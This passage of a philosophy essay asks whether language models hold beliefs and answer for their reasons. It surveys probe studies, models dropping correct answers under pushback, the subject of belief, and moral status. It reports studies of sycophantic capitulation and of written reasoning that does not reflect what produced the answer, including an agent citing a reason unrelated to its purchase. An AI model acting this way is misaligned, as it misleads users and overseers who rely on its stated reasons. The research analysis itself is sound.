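A representation must also be capable of being wrong. If flies and sometimes bees cause the same state in a frog's brain, something must make the state mistaken when a bee causes it. Otherwise, the state represents flies-or-bees. Many philosophers explain the mistake by what evolution or learning selected the state to do. Brandom faced the same problem with the pupil who wrote 11, and he solved it by appealing to the teacher. For language models, Millière and Buckner cite an argument that training on human preferences can select states for their contribution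 to factually accurate answers, and so give those states the function of representing the world.

Even then, not every representation is a belief. The program has to represent a trip costing less than 500 dollars just to process Chloe's request. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes beliefs from other representations by the standards of correctness that govern them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four practical requirements for a belief: it should track truth, be consistent with other beliefs, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model produces. Herrmann and Levinstein also found that some probes trained on ordinary statements did worse than chance on their negations. Those probes had probably learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth.

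Role-play shows how the grounds can come apart. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained models to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, and measured how far false claims from the period moved towards "true" on a probe. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also inserted such claims into the model's side of a conversation and challenged them with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claims. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

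| Training | Shift on the probe | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training, including descriptions of itself in character | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Narrow harmful training that causes broad misbehaviour | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The comparison with the last row is rough, because that row uses different statements and its probe result is for claims such as denials of historical atrocities. Still, after character training the model defended false claims about as often as the misbehaving model did, although its probe reading had moved less than half as far. Attributing the character's beliefs to the model would help someone predict its answers, and a user could fairly ask it to defend those beliefs. The probe reading suggests that the model still represented most of the claims as false.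 But as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, a probe may track how likely a statement is to appear rather than whether the model believes it.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared four measures of a model's confidence during the same conversations. In Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy stayed the same, while the probability the model gave its own wording often rose. The model's estimate of whether its answer was true barely moved, except when the user argued for a wrong answer. The reading from a probe trained on first answers rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. The probe seemed to follow whichever answer the model settled on, though this pattern did not hold on new questions for four of the other models. Smolin and Wilder's single number is therefore a good summary of how capable models decide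 at one moment, but smaller models may have no single state that plays this role throughout a conversation.

### One conversation under challenge

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, kept score in a single exchange with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in November 2025. He asked for 150 to 200 words on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and read four commitments off the answer:

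- C1: Adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies.
- C2: AI companions can provide "genuine comfort" and help isolated people.
- C3: They also carry risks, including dependency, exploitation and loss of privacy.
- C4: Bans would therefore be disproportionate, and governments should regulate instead.

He then asked the model to reconsider in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model accepted three stronger claims: that dependency can damage people's ability to form real relationships (C5), that manipulative targeting exploits lonely people for profit (C6), and that there is something troubling about companies making money from manufactured bonds (C7). But it kept C4, on the grounds that we regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that if companies are manipulating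 people's choices, C1 no longer supports C4 as it did, and that the comparison with social media doesn't explain why exploitation calls only for regulation.

For the second challenge, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model agreed that this would "directly contradict" the benefits, and made C4 conditional, so that serious, widespread harm with no remedy might justify a ban. It never said C2 was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described how a reasonable speaker would revise her view, but did not itself withdraw the earlier claim.

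The second challenge is weaker evidence than Muhammad suggests, because people can work out what follows from a supposition without giving up their own beliefs. If Ben asks Ana to suppose that the council has reopened the bridge, she can agree that he could drive across and still maintain that the bridge is closed. C2 might also be compatible with the studies, since something can comfort people and still harm them overall. The first challenge is stronger evidence because the model accepted C5 to C7 outright, but Muhammad didn't ask it why exploitation should not lead to a ban.

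Muhammad accepts that three prompts make a narrow test. He answers the objection that people hedge in the same way by arguing that others can later hold a person to what she said, whereas nothing binds Claude to its earlier answers. He also cites Brandom's view that no pattern of moves by a single individual could show that her states have conceptual content. If Brandom is right, Claude's three evasive answers can't show whether it was taking part in the practice, and neither could excellent ones. The exchange is more useful for prediction, since it suggests that the model will keep to a moderate policy under pressure. Muhammad allows that the intentional stance is often good for predicting such systems, but argues that it doesn't settle what they have withdrawn. A probe might have shown whether the model still represented C2 as true, but he studied only the text.

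### Whether models stand by their answers

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested seven models on 2,052 multiple-choice questions. They first told a model to argue for a wrong option. In a new session they let it answer the question, and if it answered correctly, they showed it its own argument for the wrong option. Qwen3.5-35B gave up 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B gave up 97.3%. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so these models might keep more of their correct answers with reasoning on.

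On the inferentialist account, the model's fault is that it gives way to bad arguments. Someone who hears a claim from Llama 3.1 8B can hardly rely on it if the model will drop the claim in response to almost any objection. An observer can still predict this behaviour easily, but would do better to attribute to the model a tendency to accept the latest argument than a belief in its first answer. The rates at which the model changes its answer do not show whether its representation of the facts changed too.

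Every model abandoned more of its answers when the prompt attributed the argument to the model's own earlier session. The average increase was 7.1 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-4B's was 18.7. A person who learned that she had argued for the opposite view yesterday would also have some reason to reconsider. But the prompt omitted that the researchers had instructed the model to argue for that option, so an assigned exercise looked like a commitment.

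A bare "Are you sure?" gives no reason to change an answer. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), one model went from 169 correct answers to 174 after being asked this, correcting seven mistakes and dropping two correct answers. Another went from 133 to 67. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that two small models gave up 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers under pressure, but replaced only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers with correct ones. Simple doubt was more effective than an emotional appeal at making the Qwen model give way, and the reverse was true of the Llama model. An emotional appeal provides no evidence about whether an answer is correct, so a speaker who gives way to one isn't treating the challenge as a reason. The paper also found no usable direction in the models' internal activity that corresponded to giving way.

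Tran tested the effect of disagreeing with a model's answer separately from the effect of supplying another one. Of 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong when asked a second time, further repetition corrected two and a fresh chat corrected none. Supplying the correct answer corrected 75 to 95%, depending on the wording, but supplying a plausible wrong answer also overturned many correct ones. On Brandom's account, people can take one another's word, so it can be reasonable for a model to accept an answer from a user. But if the model accepts right and wrong answers alike, its agreement gives the user no additional evidence that her answer is correct.

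*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that some models now object to users' false statements, but often indirectly and with mixed signals, and that their responses did little to correct people's misconceptions. This ambiguity is a problem for scorekeeping, because a user who can't tell whether the model has rejected her claim doesn't know which commitments to hold it to.

A model's earlier answers can also influence its answers to different questions, even when nobody has asked it to be consistent. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) traced this influence to a single direction in each model's internal activity, shared across topics. This is some evidence that the model has an internal record of the position it has taken, which could help someone predict its later answers. But the same influence could cause one mistake to lead to others, whereas a person committed to a claim should withdraw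 it when she discovers that it is mistaken.

### Whether the stated reasons made the difference

Chloe's program gave a reason that had played no part in its purchase. Researchers can look for similar cases by comparing a model's written reasoning when its answers differ. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) collected pairs of responses in which the same model gave opposite answers to a question under two conditions. The step-by-step reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs with the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed reliably with its answer. In one condition it cited facts such as a person's birthplace, and in the other it stated that it had no specific knowledge.

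If a model writes nearly the same reasoning for "yes" and for "no", that reasoning is unlikely to explain its choice. Still, a similarity score may give little weight to one decisive sentence, so a high score doesn't show that the reasoning never mattered.

Researchers also slip a hint into a question and, if it changes the model's answer, check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models trained to reason at length before answering (QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) gave much more faithful accounts than models without this training. However, the study used only hints that encourage a model to agree with the user. Other researchers have shortened the written reasoning or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answer depends on that reasoning. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the validity of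 the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct.

How much an unfaithful explanation matters depends on the explanation's purpose. On the representational ground, it is a false report of what produced the answer. On the predictive ground, an observer should ignore it if some other reason predicts the model's choices better. On the inferentialist ground, it remains a claim others can challenge, like the evidence the prejudiced juror recited. But Chloe also needs to know what led to the purchase if she is going to let the program book her next flight.

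### Which thing has the belief

When Chloe says "It promised to stay under 500 dollars," she may be referring to the trained model, the conversation, the friendly character who signed the messages, or the product she paid for. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares candidates for the subject. It reports that David Chalmers rejects the trained model because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. A particular piece of hardware is not a much better candidate, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and one chip may serve many users at once.

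Another candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. But if the service switches to a different model halfway through, the conversation will have had two subjects. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers prefers the whole thread of conversation, with its memory. He attributes only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to the agents we talk to.

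Jonathan Birch thinks that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next, so no lasting subject exists. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also draws on stored results from processing the earlier text. After 100 tokens, Llama 3 70B has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to that earlier processing to use in its next prediction. They think this favours the view that the subject is the virtual instance, but they also take seriously the view that it is a persona, within one conversation or across many. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the view that the subject is the character that user and model create together, comparing it to characters that two people sustain in a game of Dungeons & Dragons.

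Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a case's estimates came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written. What a model says in one conversation therefore helps predict what it will say in another, but evidence from that second conversation predicts it better.

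For prediction, it makes sense to attribute general knowledge to the trained model and a conclusion about one case to the conversation that produced it. The representational ground favours the virtual instance because the relevant internal states occur there. But a subject that can be held to a promise must still exist when somebody complains. Suppose Chloe makes her request on Monday, a separate process using another model buys the ticket on Tuesday, and she complains in a new chat on Thursday. No virtual instance lasts that long, and perhaps no thread does. The product does, and the company keeps its records. Similarly, an employer's promises still hold when its clerks change shifts.

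In this case, the commitment is better attributed to the product than to the character. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses how people can recognise an AI character without identifying it as the same individual they met before. If another company used the same cheerful character, Chloe would recognise it, but she couldn't ask that company for her 120 dollars.

### Answering for reasons and being harmed

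If people came to hold a program itself answerable for its reasons, they might also wonder whether deleting it would wrong it. That is a separate question, because being answerable is different from being able to be harmed. A travel company, for example, is answerable for its promises but can't feel pain, while a cat can suffer but isn't answerable for anything. Simonelli's proposal that sapience can exist without sentience allows for a machine that gives and understands reasons but feels nothing.

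Beckmann and Butlin describe two possible requirements for being harmed: consciousness, and a reasonably coherent set of desires or values, without which a system seems to have no interests to damage. Standing by an answer or explaining it faithfully doesn't show that a system meets either requirement. Millière and Buckner add that even a system that learns to pursue goals need not be conscious. They cite a survey in which 67% of American adults attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT, but report that most philosophers and cognitive scientists think current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some doubters think consciousness depends on a living body, and others think the models lack features such as the right kind of feedback loops.

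Butlin and Viebahn think a speaker must have interests before anyone can sanction it. If they are right, anything answerable for its assertions can also be harmed. But we would then have to find out whether a program has interests before calling it answerable, and we could not learn that from its skill at giving reasons. If they are wrong, a program could be answerable without having interests.

A program's claim to feel pain wouldn't settle whether it does. People usually believe someone who says she is in pain unless they have reason to doubt it. But a language model learned to write from people who feel pain, so it could produce "Deleting me would hurt" whether or not it felt anything.

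Even if something in the system could be harmed, it might not be the thing that is responsible for the ticket. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Birch thinks the only plausible candidates for consciousness are the hardware and a single pass through the network, which produces one token. The promise to Chloe was several tokens long, so no single pass produced all of it, and the hardware may have been serving other customers by the time she complained.
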